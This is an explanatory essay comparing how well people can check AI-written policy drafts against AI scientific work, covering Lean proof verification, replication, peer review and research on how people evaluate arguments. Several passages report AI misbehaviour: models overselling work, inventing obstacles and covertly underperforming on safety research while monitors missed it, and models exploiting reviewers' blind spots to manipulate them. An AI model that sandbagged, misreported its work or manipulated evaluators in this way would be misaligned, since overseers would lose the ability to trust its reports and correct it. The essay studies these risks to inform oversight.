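# Checking AI policy and advocacy work compared with checking AI scientific work

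## Why the comparison matters and what is being compared

People use AI systems to draft laws, consultation responses, briefings and campaign letters, and also to write code, design experiments and prove theorems. In both kinds of work, someone, here called the evaluator, has to decide whether the output is good enough to accept or act on. Oversight means checking an AI's work with the power to reject or correct it. People who think about oversight disagree over whether policy work or scientific work is easier to check.

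Some hold that policy work is easier to check than scientific work. A policy exists to serve people, and people are the best authority on what they want. A tenant doesn't need a laboratory to judge a proposed rent law. She can read the summary, think about her own flat, and object. The arguments are in ordinary language, and legislatures, courts and newspapers have centuries of practice at finding flaws in such arguments. Only a few specialists can check a new result in algebraic geometry, and they may need months to do it.

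Others hold that policy is harder to check, and the same tenant can illustrate their view. She checks the draft with her own judgement, and persuasive writing can sway that judgement. If an AI writes well enough, she may find a bad proposal as convincing as a good one, and she has no other way to test it. A chemist can run the reaction, and its yield doesn't depend on how well the paper is written. A proof assistant such as Lean, a program that checks every step of a formally written proof, rejects a proof with a gap regardless of the prose around it.

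### The proposal for a science-only AI

Part of the interest in this question comes from a proposal to keep some AI systems from learning about people at all. Kumar and Garrabrant (2019), in *Thoughts on Human Models*, urged safety researchers to put more effort into advanced AI that works without human models, meaning whatever a system has learned about how people think, judge and approve. A system with a good psychological model of its users can infer what mistakes they will make and which loopholes they will overlook. Designers who build a system that models people accurately are therefore, on this argument, not far from building one that manipulates them. (They also thought a reviewer's approval is better evidence of quality when the system has not modelled the reviewer.)

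Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, described a design of this sort called STEM AI. Developers would train a model purely on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. They would also use transparency tools, methods for inspecting what goes on inside a model, to confirm that it considers nothing outside those problems. Such a model could be very good at research and still be far less able to trick people than a model with a detailed picture of their behaviour.

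Hubinger had many doubts about science-only AI. A model that considers only scientific problems might build other models that consider more. The most capable science-only systems would probably still end up at odds with humans, and the hope was only that leaving people out would make this easier to prevent. Their work on protein folding or nanotechnology might bring larger economic gains than any other form of AI. But they could not help with alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend, because their safety depends on never thinking about people. Hubinger feared that much stronger technology would make the next AI easier to build without making it easier to align.

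Kumar and Garrabrant had raised a broader version of the problem. They asked how anyone would get to a better future from a superintelligent tool that encodes nobody's values, even if it had solved theorem proving or manufacturing with atomic precision. A more ordinary version of the problem arises with much less capable systems. If a science-only AI designs a good malaria vaccine, a regulator still has to license it, a funder has to pay for it, health ministries have to choose it over more bed nets, and parents have to bring their children to the clinic. Until they act, the discovery changes very little. Getting them to act takes a great deal of explaining, advising and drafting. An AI that helps with this is human-facing, meaning that it writes for people, advises them or talks with them, and it can hardly do that well without some model of them.

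Pairing a science-only AI in the laboratory with a closely watched human-facing AI in the ministry makes sense if people can easily check policy drafts. If the drafts are hard to check, the arrangement keeps manipulation out of the laboratory but allows it where people decide what to do with the results. It is also difficult to keep information about people out of the laboratory. Kumar and Garrabrant give the example of a mass transit system for a new city, an engineering problem that nobody can specify without saying something about passengers. They point out that even abstract puzzles carry traces of whoever set them.

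Science-only AI is still a proposal. Programs that predict protein structures need no knowledge of people, but each does one narrow job. The leading general models learn from enormous amounts of human material. OpenAI's (2026) public summary of training content for GPT-6 Astra lists more than a million hours of video and more than a million hours of audio, including conversation and instruction. Anthropic's (2026) equivalent summary for Claude Opus 5 describes web crawlers that may collect most forms of publicly available online data. Each company also offers a single model for both kinds of work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 lists knowledge work and novel mathematical and scientific reasoning among the model's improvements, and OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra presents science alongside professional work.

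The same model may write both the analysis of an experiment and a ministerial briefing, with the same knowledge of how readers judge what it writes. If its scientific work is easier to check, that advantage must therefore come from the checks that scientists have.

### Policy work, advocacy and persuasion

Policy work means drafting laws, rules, briefings and recommendations for someone who must decide. Advocacy means writing to win support for a position fixed in advance. The two can draw on the same facts and look alike on the page, but only the policy adviser is free to report that the idea is bad. The checking also differs, because a minister who asks for a briefing is both its reader and its evaluator. A charity director who approves a campaign letter is judging partly how well it will persuade someone else, who has no part in the check.

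Persuasion is changing what someone believes or does through communication, fairly or unfairly. Manipulation is persuasion that deceives people or bypasses their reasoning. An official who changes a legislator's mind by showing her an accurate table of hospital waiting times has persuaded her. If the official first deletes the two rows that count against the official's position, the official has manipulated her, even though every number left in the table is true. An evaluator therefore cannot mark a draft down just for being persuasive, because a sound case ought to persuade.

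### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, places research tasks on a spectrum from "crisp" to "fuzzy", using terms from a 2024 essay by the alignment researcher Jan Leike. At the crisp end, people can verify success and experts reliably agree on the answer, as with proving a mathematical result or writing the code for an experiment. The criteria are harder to specify toward the fuzzy end, where reasonable experts may disagree, as they do about what a research paper implies.

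Scientific work and policy work both include crisp and fuzzy tasks. For example, interpreting an experiment is a fuzzy scientific task, and checking whether a clause in a draft bill refers to a section that exists is a crisp policy task.

A fuzzy task can still be easy to check. Most people can see at once whether a photograph contains a bus, though few could write down the rule they are using. Bowkis and colleagues call a fuzzy task hard to supervise only when human judgement about it is systematically flawed. Those who think policy work is easy to check expect judging a draft to be a lot like spotting the bus. Their opponents expect evaluators to make systematic errors that a capable writer could learn to exploit. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith (2025) sorts research by how people can evaluate it and groups some political debate with philosophy, where evaluators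 have to rely mainly on thinking and arguing.

Some informal evidence suggests that AI output is worse where checking is weak. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, Greenblatt (2026) describes AIs that oversell their work and play down problems, mostly on larger and more difficult tasks. Greenblatt attributes this mainly to how developers grade hard-to-check tasks during training, and adds that the models often seem to barely try on conceptual and writing tasks. Much policy work is conceptual writing, so the same problems may appear there, but this is one researcher's experience with early 2026 models and Greenblatt did not measure policy drafts.

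### Judging the text and judging where it came from

An evaluator can look at an output or at the process that produced it. In Carlsmith's example, someone checking whether a string theory textbook is accurate can read it and try to follow the claims, or ask about the professors who wrote it and the peer review it went through. Most real evaluation mixes the two, often without anybody noticing.

In Carlsmith's other example, Bob gives a detective a detailed and consistent alibi for the night of a murder. The detective believes him, partly because of the detail and partly because Bob does not seem capable of inventing so much of it. If Bob were a superintelligence, the same story would be much weaker evidence, because the strength of a text as evidence depends on what the reader knows about the writer.

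Offices have long treated a forty-page briefing with full references as a sign that somebody spent weeks on the subject. An AI can produce one in minutes, so length and polish are no longer strong evidence of the work behind it. Carlsmith makes a related point about research. People who review a colleague's work often have good evidence that the colleague is honestly trying to get it right, and such evidence may be harder to find with an AI.

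Developers can partly make up for this by studying how a model behaves on tasks with known answers and how well that behaviour carries over to harder tasks, or by examining the model's internal workings. An official reviewing a draft can ask for simpler information, such as the model's instructions and the documents it used.

### Three kinds of claim in one memo

Policy memos contain facts, predictions, and claims about values or priorities, often within a few lines of each other. Here is an invented one, from an adviser to a town council:

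> Last winter the town's three night shelters turned people away on 41 nights. If the council keeps the central library open overnight from December to February, that number will fall by half. The council should take the £180,000 this would cost from the road repair budget, because a night outdoors in January does more harm than a pothole.

The 41 nights are a factual claim, which a clerk can check in an afternoon by calling the shelters and having them count the nights in their logs. The count doesn't depend on how well the memo is written. But this check doesn't protect the council against a memo that leaves out relevant facts. A fourth shelter, just over the town boundary, may have had empty beds on most of those nights, and the clerk will find that out only by thinking to ask.

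The promised halving and the £180,000 are both predictions, although the £180,000 looks like a fact. The halving can't be checked against a log because it concerns next winter. Before the vote, an evaluator can look at what happened in other towns that opened a building overnight, ask how the adviser arrived at a half, and check how the adviser's earlier forecasts turned out. After the winter, the evaluator can look at the actual number, but a mild January would also lower it, and the council will already have spent the money.

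Deciding that a night spent sleeping outdoors is worse than an unrepaired pothole is a value judgement. Councillors and the residents who elect them have the standing to make it, and no amount of expertise entitles an AI to overrule them. The case that policy work is easy to check is strongest for judgements like this one. But the judgement also depends on facts. Potholes injure cyclists, and a councillor who had seen last year's injury figures might weigh the two harms differently or ask why the money has to come from roads.

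All of these claims are made in the same tone. A councillor who learns that the figure of 41 nights is correct may well become more confident in the predicted halving, even though the shelters' logs are no evidence for it. Scientific papers also mix their claims, since a measurement usually comes with a forecast of where it will lead and an argument for why it matters. But another laboratory can repeat the measurement and ignore the rest. The council cannot act on the shelter count alone, because the recommendation also depends on the prediction and the ranking.

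### What to ask of a check

The phone call, the comparison with other towns and the council's vote are all checks, and they are good for different things. Four questions help to tell how much any check is worth:

- What standard does it apply, and did anyone fix that standard before seeing the output?
- How soon does the evaluator get an answer, and does it come before the decision?
- How independent is it of the author?
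- What does a missed error cost, and can anyone undo the damage?

A proof assistant does well on most of these. Its rules of inference are fixed, it usually returns a result quickly, and good writing doesn't affect the result. A careful second reading of the library memo is just as quick, but the standard depends on the reader, who is the person the memo was meant to convince.

An independent check is a test whose result does not depend on how convincing the evaluator finds the output. The call to the shelters meets this definition. Asking another AI for a second opinion is harder to classify. It may catch many errors, but Bowkis and colleagues warn that AI agents with shared weights (the numbers a model learns in training), training data or training methods tend to make correlated errors, so two of them may agree and both be wrong for the same reason.

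The harm from a missed error depends more on the decision that follows than on the check. Carlsmith points out that if flattering or gamed output spoils an attempt to train a more capable AI, the developers lose time and money and try again, but if it hides a flaw in the argument that a dangerous system is safe, they may not get a second attempt. Bowkis and colleagues add that science has survived a lot of poor individual judgement because later work exposed the mistakes, which helps only where people can tolerate being wrong in the meantime. Policy decisions vary in how easily they can be reversed. A council can close a library it has opened, but a pension promise, or a licensing rule around which an industry has built its factories, may last for decades.

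## How AI scientific work is checked, and where the checks stop

A proof assistant requires less judgement from the evaluator than almost any other check on scientific work, but it still requires some. Experiments and replications require much more.

### What a proof assistant does

In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026), the mathematician Thomas Hales describes a formal proof as one that has been checked, in practice by a computer, all the way down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. The person writing the proof gives the checking program both the statement and its proof in the program's own formal language.

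Writing a formal proof in Lean is laborious because ordinary proofs leave so much out. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* explains that human authors skip obvious steps and rely on centuries of published work, while Lean requires every step and starts from the small part of mathematics that people have already formalized. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives an example in Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026). One step in a short, well-known proof is that a computer can combine some strings of bits reasonably quickly. Fortnow left this out of an earlier write-up because he thought it was obvious, but it is very complicated to formalize.

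People used to formalize proofs by hand. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 work-years, according to Hales. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had formalized Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, in 13 million lines of Lean.

A small part of the proof-checking program, called the kernel, goes through the proof and accepts or rejects it. Kernels can have bugs, so programmers have written versions of Lean's kernel in several languages. *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, in the Hindustan Times, points out that a bug in one version is unlikely to turn up in another.

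People still have to check that the formal statement means what they intend. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives two lines of code that look like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ is not equal to cⁿ. But Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. This mistake would do little harm, because nobody could prove the statement, and the failure would reveal the mistake. A mistake that made a statement easier to prove would be worse, because the proof would succeed without revealing it.

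Reading the statement can itself be a lot of work. A recent formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib, the library of formal mathematics that Lean users share and vet. The AI company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups. The statement of that theorem depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library, and the Xena post's author had not met anyone who had carefully checked the hardest definitions.

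Sometimes the formal statement is a different theorem from the paper's main one. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and 290 of its theorems came with Lean code. In about 38 of those cases, roughly one in eight, the code does not state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI had never said that it did. One paper proves a conjecture from 1960 in full generality, but the main theorem in its Lean code is a corollary from the middle of the paper. An evaluator who knew only that the paper came with Lean code could easily think Lean had checked much more than it had.

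### The proofs of VP ≠ VNP

On 23 November 2026 Anthropic released an AI-written proof of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture that Leslie Valiant made in 1979, and OpenAI released another later the same day. The conjecture concerns a quantity called the permanent. For a 2×2 table of numbers with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the permanent is ad + bc. Changing the plus to a minus gives the more familiar determinant, ad − bc. For an n×n table A the permanent is

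$$\mathrm{perm}(A)=\sum_{\pi} a_{1\pi(1)}\,a_{2\pi(2)}\cdots a_{n\pi(n)}$$

where π runs over every way of giving each row a column of its own. In words, pick one entry from each row so that no two share a column, multiply them together, and add up the products for every possible way of picking. The determinant is the same sum with minus signs on half the terms. A 13×13 table already gives more than six billion terms. Mathematicians have long known shortcuts for the determinant, and Valiant conjectured that the permanent has none.

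Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), also by Fortnow, gives the exact version. An algebraic circuit starts from variables and constants and only adds and multiplies, and it can reuse intermediate results. VP contains the families of polynomials, with polynomially many variables and polynomial degree, that polynomial-size circuits can compute. VNP contains the families obtained by summing a VP polynomial over exponentially many settings of some of its variables. Valiant showed that the permanent is as hard as anything in VNP, so proving that it has no polynomial-size circuits would prove VP ≠ VNP.

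Anthropic's proof shows that, for some positive constant c and large enough n, such a circuit needs at least 2^(c(log n)^(4/3)) operations. A polynomial nᵏ equals 2^(k log n). However large k is, c(log n)^(4/3) eventually exceeds k log n, so no polynomial number of operations is enough. OpenAI's proof has 5/4 in place of 4/3, which gives a weaker bound that still grows faster than every polynomial.

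Both proofs come with Lean versions. According to Aaronson's *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), these certify correctness well beyond what journals normally require. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports that three independently written checkers had accepted Anthropic's proof within days. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* quotes Anthropic's documentation as saying that no human mathematician had checked the proof. It also notes the documentation's caution that Lean does not establish whether the formal statements capture everything in the paper.

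Nobody has to read the 70-page paper to know that the formal steps follow, but somebody does have to read the definitions. Suppose the Lean definition of a circuit mistakenly counted an intermediate result again every time the calculation used it. Lean could accept a flawless proof about such circuits, but the theorem would be weaker than Valiant's conjecture, because it is easier to prove that a calculation must be long if it cannot save and reuse intermediate results.

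The result's implications for the rest of the field are less clear. It does not settle P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Fortnow thinks an answer remains far out of reach, partly because algebraic circuits may be much weaker than ordinary computers. Aaronson went from 95% to 96% confident that P ≠ NP, and after a few more days of results, he felt for the first time that a proof might not be far off. They agree on the theorem but disagree about what it leads to, and a proof assistant cannot help resolve that disagreement.

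### How the Riemann hypothesis proof was checked

The Riemann hypothesis, posed in 1859, is about where the zeta function equals zero, which affects how far the prime numbers can stray from their expected pattern. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it with Claude and released the proof on 20 November 2026 as about 17 million lines of Lean. The maintainers of Lean and Mathlib certified it the next day. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) explains how they did this and goes through four questions from the Xena post, which was published eight days before the proof.

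They first asked whether the statement was right. Experts in Lean and number theory had already vetted Mathlib's formal statement of the hypothesis. Loeffler and Stoll had reported it in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), more than a year before anyone had a proof, so neither Alpöge nor Claude could have adjusted it to fit what they could prove. The statement is also short: wherever the zeta function equals zero, leaving aside the negative even integers and the point 1, the real part of the input is one half.

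Then they had to check whether the code compiled, meaning that Lean could process all of it without errors. Dozens of people reported that it did. Compiling it takes a powerful computer. When Anthropic asked the Xena author to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the author's computer ran out of memory, and Anthropic had to lend one with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

The next step was to check that the code proved that statement and not one that only looked the same, since 17 million lines of code could redefine a familiar name somewhere. Members of the community wrote a separate file that contained the statement and imported only Mathlib. Two independent tools compared the statement in that file with the theorem that Alpöge's code proves, and the statement and theorem matched.

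Last, they checked the proof itself with Lean's official kernel and several others. Two of these, con-leche and con-ron, have been formally proven unable to accept a false proof, provided that standard set theory is sound. They ran the checkers on an inert export, so malicious code in the original files could not interfere.

The mathematician Andrew Sutherland published a log of the checks in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). It records that the proof depends only on Lean's three standard axioms. This matters because someone writing a Lean file can declare new axioms, and could in principle assume the statement they are meant to prove. Some of the log takes expertise to read. For example, older versions of con-leche and con-ron declined the proof rather than rejecting it, because they did not support one kind of definition in it. A newer version of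 con-leche accepted the proof in just over three minutes.

Sutherland ran these checks with Claude Code, a tool from the company whose model had helped to find the proof. The evaluator does not have to trust Claude, because the kernels produce the result and anyone with about 100 gigabytes of memory can download the files and run the checks again. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo replicated the checks and found no errors, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026).

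Certifying a proof does not mean that anyone understands it. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge said he was releasing a complete argument before he had mastered the mathematics around it. When OpenAI released its results in October, Aaronson (2026) wrote that apparently almost none of them had yet been understood by any human. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked for years on a problem that one of those papers solved, found the paper impossible to read without AI help and asked OpenAI's model to explain part of it. Such an explanation is ordinary prose that no kernel has checked, so a mathematician who wants to know why the theorem is true must again judge what an AI writes.

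### Experiments and trials

Most science has no proof-checking kernel. In an experiment, researchers test a prediction by collecting data under a protocol, which says what they will do, what they will compare it with and what they will measure. An AI can write the prediction and the protocol, but its arguments cannot change how the patients or cells respond.

In the 1980s, for example, doctors gave the drugs encainide and flecainide to people who had survived heart attacks. The reasoning was good, since certain irregular heartbeats made death more likely and these drugs suppressed them. *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* (Echt, Liebson and colleagues, 1991) reported a trial that randomly assigned such patients to one of the drugs or a placebo. Of the 755 patients on the drugs, 63 died, compared with 26 of the 743 on the placebo.

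Many doctors believed the theory, but their belief had no effect on the count of deaths. Somebody still had to decide to count deaths, because a trial that measured only heart rhythm would have shown a success, much as a proof assistant will accept a correct proof of the wrong statement.

People also have to judge the analysis. Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018), in *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, gave 29 teams the same records and asked whether football referees were more likely to give red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not, though all of them made defensible choices. A human team usually tries a handful of analyses, but an AI can run hundreds in an afternoon and report the most striking one, and readers may never learn about the others.

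Researchers can guard against this by registering in advance what they will measure. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) looked at large US-government-funded heart trials. Before 2000, 17 of 30 found a significant benefit. From 2000, when researchers had to register their main outcome beforehand, 2 of 25 did. Other things changed in those years too, so registration may not explain the whole drop.

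And however clean the result, somebody must decide how far it carries. A drug that works in mice may fail in people, and a treatment that works in a university hospital may do less in a rural clinic. (The same problem comes up when governments run trials of policies.)

### Replication by other people

Replication tests whether a result depended on the people who first got it. Another team follows the published method, collects new data and compares its result with the original.

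Many results fail when the study is repeated. *Estimating the Reproducibility of Psychological Science* (Open Science Collaboration, 2015) repeated 100 psychology studies. Almost all of the originals had reported a statistically significant effect, but 36% of the repeats found one. The rate was higher in a smaller economics project. *Evaluating Replicability of Laboratory Experiments in Economics* (Camerer, Dreber and colleagues, 2016) found a significant effect in the same direction for 11 of 18 experiments. In cancer biology, *Investigating the Replicability of Preclinical Cancer Biology* (Errington, Mathur and colleagues, 2021) found that effects were typically 85% smaller the second time.

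Newer and larger projects have found broadly similar results. Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Replicability of the Social and Behavioural Sciences*, tested claims from 164 papers across many journals, and about half of the papers replicated. The Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative (2025), in *Estimating the Replicability of Brazilian Biomedical Science*, estimated a replication rate of 15% to 45% for a set of common laboratory methods. The range is wide because the project applied five different criteria to the same experiments. Whether two results agree is partly a matter of judgement, and a failed replication may mean that the first result was a fluke, that the second team made a mistake, or that an unrecorded detail matters.

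Replication is also slow. The cancer biology team set out to repeat 193 experiments and finished 50 in about eight years. No paper described its methods fully enough for the team to design a repeat without asking the original authors for more detail. An evaluator who has to decide this month whether to act on an AI's finding will usually have only the first result.

### Carlsmith's three kinds of research

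Carlsmith's essay on automating alignment research describes three kinds of research and argues that each is harder to evaluate than the one before. In what he calls number-go-up research, people try to improve a score that everyone accepts, such as how fast a program runs. Normal science is ordinary empirical work, and people check much of it with experiments and argue about the rest. Conceptual research has no such score or experiment to rely on, so people have to think the arguments through. Some political debate falls into this third group, so on his account it is among the hardest work to check.

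The order seems broadly right, though it rests on argument, not measurement. Mathematics fits it awkwardly, because a proof is pure reasoning and yet now has the strictest check of all. Mathematicians spent more than a century agreeing on rules exact enough for a machine to apply. How hard work is to check depends on whether people have agreed beforehand on what would count as a mistake, not on how abstract the work is. On most political questions, they haven't agreed.

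Policy drafts and scientific papers both contain some conceptual work, and for that part reviewers have little to go on except careful reading.

### How well reviewers and AI systems do

Reviewers who read a paper carefully still miss many of its errors. In *Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers and Asking Them to Sign Their Reports* (1998), Godlee, Gale and Martyn planted eight weaknesses in a paper that the medical journal BMJ had already accepted. The 221 reviewers who sent in reports found two on average, and 16% found none. In *What Errors Do Peer Reviewers Detect, and Does Training Improve Their Ability to Detect Them?* (2008), Schroter, Black and colleagues sent about 600 BMJ reviewers three papers with nine major errors in each. The reviewers found an average of 2.6 to 3 errors per paper, and training barely helped.

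These studies are old and cover one field. They may also slightly understate how many errors reviewers catch, since a reviewer who has found one fatal flaw has little reason to list others. Still, the reviewers were experts reading papers in their own subject, and they missed most of the planted errors. The researchers who planted the errors had no practice at fooling reviewers, whereas developers who train a model on human approval may reward the errors that people overlook.

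AI reports also get less reliable as they move from calculation to interpretation. In *Kosmos*, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) describe an AI system that reads papers, analyses a dataset for hours and writes up what it finds. They had scientists check 102 statements from its reports, and 79% were accurate. The figure was 86% for statements based on data analysis, 82% for statements about the literature, and 58% for statements that combined evidence into an interpretation.

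An evaluator can check an analysis by rerunning it and a citation by looking it up, but she has to know the field to check an interpretation. Interpretations are also what most readers want from such a report, and only 58% of those evaluated were correct. That figure is rough because it is based on only about 20 statements, and it describes a system from 2025. The analyses and the literature review may well be better now.

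### The strain on checking in 2026

Scientists now have more output to check. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the US and UK, who reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. The researchers conclude that the bottleneck is moving to later stages such as testing and checking. These are the scientists' own impressions, but they fit with how long experiments take, since Claude can propose a hundred experiments in a morning while a cell culture still takes as long to grow as it did in 2020.

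Journals and archives are also under strain. Monthly submissions to the preprint server arXiv roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September 2026. On 1 October, arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month, calling the cap a stopgap in response to AI. Submissions still rose to 42,152 that month. A cap like this protects moderators' time but doesn't show which papers are right.

These checks test the work an AI hands over, but none of them shows whether the AI could have done better. OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026) reports that staff had seen GPT-6 Astra abandon working solutions and invent obstacles while doing safety research. They then gave the model matched coding tasks. It completed about 16% of the graded items when they described the work as research on making AI more capable, and about 10% when they described it as safety research. An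 earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed almost no gap.

The model did not say it was holding back, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it. The drop in performance was associated with ethical doubts about the tasks, some of which involved teaching models to evade monitoring. OpenAI thinks openly refusing would arguably have been right in many of those cases. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, the training stage that rewards a model for good results, but OpenAI did not find the exact cause.

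Coding with graded items is about as easy to check as research gets, and the grading correctly gave the poor work low scores. But OpenAI could tell that the model was underperforming only because it could compare the results with those from the same kind of task described differently. A laboratory that asks for one analysis has no such comparison, so if the answer is thin, the staff will probably conclude that the problem was hard.

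## What people can judge for themselves in a policy draft

Evaluators mostly have to judge a policy draft by reading it and thinking it through, because a proof checker can't verify it and few drafts come with a trial. Philosophers have argued for more than two thousand years about how good ordinary people are at this.

### The builder and the shoemaker

In *Politics*, Aristotle considers whether ordinary citizens should elect officials and hold them to account. One objection is that only a doctor can tell whether another doctor has done a good job, and that the same is true of government. Aristotle replies that people who are individually worse judges than an expert may together judge as well or better. He adds that in some crafts the maker is not the best judge of the product. The head of a household judges a house better than its builder, a steersman judges a rudder better than the carpenter,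 and the host of a dinner judges the food better than the cook.

The American philosopher John Dewey made a similar argument in *The Public and Its Problems*, which began as lectures in 1926. He was answering the journalist Walter Lippmann, who thought most policy questions were so remote from ordinary life that public opinion about them would be ill-informed and easy to manipulate. Dewey agreed that experts should do the research. But he thought that whoever wears a shoe knows best that it pinches and where, even if the shoemaker knows best how to fix it. In his view, ordinary people don't need to know how to carry out an investigation, as long as they can judge how its findings bear on their common concerns. He thought experts who governed alone would lose touch with the needs they were supposed to serve, and he valued elections largely because the arguments before a vote reveal those needs.

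An AI that drafts policy is like Dewey's shoemaker. It proposes a remedy, and the people who will live with the remedy judge it. But Dewey wrote that nobody could know how well the public would judge until open inquiry had replaced secrecy, propaganda and misrepresentation. A reader who gets the facts and the recommendation from the same AI may not have the benefit of such inquiry.

### Knowing one's interests and deciding what matters

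The shoe comparison relies partly on the idea that people know a lot about their own interests. A nurse who works late shifts knows that a bus service ending at eleven will leave her stranded, which the transport planner may not know. But she can also misjudge her interests, for example by supporting a cut in fares without realising that the bus company will drop her route to pay for it. Her approval is good evidence that the policy would help her, but better information can outweigh it.

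The other idea applies to questions of value. Suppose the residents of a town understand the costs and would still rather have a quiet high street than a busy one. A planner who tells them they are mistaken has no measurement to point to. Their considered approval is part of what makes the quiet street right for that town. (It is only part, because a majority can approve of something that treats a minority badly.)

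The residents' approval has to be well considered, so it counts for little if someone deceived or rushed them. This makes the second idea more vulnerable to a persuasive AI than the first. If an AI misleads the nurse about the buses, she will find out at the stop. If it gradually persuades the town to care less about quiet, the residents may sincerely endorse the new preference, and nothing that happens later has to contradict it. An outsider could only ask how they came to change their minds, including whether they had the relevant facts, whether they heard the other side, and whether they would still approve if they knew how the AI had chosen its arguments.

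The person evaluating a policy draft is often not someone who will live with the policy. If a town council opens its library overnight, people with nowhere to sleep will use it, but the councillors who judge the proposal presumably have homes. They can't tell from their own interests whether a homeless woman would feel safe there, so they have to ask her.

### How people guard against being misled

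Psychologists have a more general reason to trust readers. *Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber, Clément and colleagues, 2010) argues that people have mental mechanisms for avoiding misinformation from others. Communication is useful, but speakers often gain by misleading their listeners, and without a defence, listening would often do people more harm than good. The researchers compare this vigilance to walking down a crowded street. People walk close to strangers without fear, but they casually watch where everyone is going and pay more attention when somebody behaves oddly.

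These defences appear early. At 16 months, children notice when someone uses a familiar word for the wrong thing, and by age two they often try to correct statements they think are false. Four-year-olds can predict that a dishonest person will give them false information.

People may check a claim more carefully when they have something at stake. If so, a resident will probably read the clause about her own street closely and skim a definition on page 30, even if the definition affects her more. In one early experiment, participants read made-up vocabulary such as "A Monishna is a star", followed by a signal that the sentence was true or false. When the experimenters distracted them during the signal, they tended to remember false sentences as true. This and similar experiments seemed to show that people believe whatever they hear unless something makes them stop and think. Sperber and colleagues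 reply that participants had no reason to care what a Monishna was. The effect disappeared in a later experiment with sentences such as "Patrick is a good father", whose falsity would matter to a listener.

People can assess the source of a message or its content. A good source must be both competent and well-meaning, and people often judge this on little evidence. They form an impression of someone's trustworthiness after seeing a face for a tenth of a second. They are also bad at detecting lies from a speaker's behaviour, even when the speaker is three years old. An AI's memo lacks even these weak clues, since it gives readers no face or behaviour to judge.

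Judging the content depends less on knowing the author. Mercier and Sperber (2019) note that a competent audience finds a mathematical proof just as convincing from a scoundrel as from a saint. In an experiment they describe, people read equally strong arguments from sources they either strongly trusted or strongly distrusted, and the source did not seem to affect how they rated the arguments. Mercier and Sperber do expect the source to affect how much effort readers put into following an argument.

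This suggests that a reader can judge whether an AI's conclusion follows without first settling whether the AI means well. But while a proof contains nearly everything a competent reader needs, a policy memo usually rests on outside facts, which the reader has to take on trust or check.

### Being strict with other people's arguments

People are also stricter with other people's arguments than with their own. In *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (2016), Trouche, Johansson and colleagues showed this by tricking people into evaluating their own arguments. They asked 237 people to choose an answer to each of five short logic problems and explain it. Then they showed the problems again, each with an answer and argument supposedly from another participant. For one problem, the researchers misreported each participant's earlier answer and presented the participant's real answer and argument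 as someone else's.

Afterwards, 53% of the participants said they had noticed, and the researchers left them out of the main analysis. The others rejected their own argument 56% of the time. They rejected arguments for wrong answers more often (66%) than arguments for right ones (41%).

A second experiment, with 174 people, produced similar figures of 58%, 69% and 43%. It also tested whether people had improved just because they saw the problems twice. Participants first gave a quick answer, then returned to it and wrote a justification. When they did, they changed 13% of their right answers and 17% of their wrong ones, so thinking up arguments for their answers hardly helped them notice their mistakes. They got better at telling right answers from wrong ones only when they thought the argument was somebody else's.

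An AI's draft is somebody else's argument, so these results favour the person checking it. But the improvement was limited. In the first experiment, the share of right answers rose from 41% to 62%. By then nearly everyone was choosing between two answers, so random guessing would have got about half right. Participants also rejected about two in five sound arguments. The tasks were short logic problems, and nobody had written the arguments to mislead participants.

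A further problem for advocacy is that people examine an argument less carefully when they agree with its conclusion. Trouche and colleagues note that they then accept more arguments and are worse at telling good ones from bad. A charity director who asks an AI for a letter opposing a new road already agrees with its conclusion, so she will probably check it as leniently as if she had written it herself. Officials at the roads ministry are likely to read it more strictly, but only after she has sent it. A minister who asks for a briefing with an open mind is better placed to judge it, but one who has already announced the policy is in much the same position as the director.

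### The orator and the doctor

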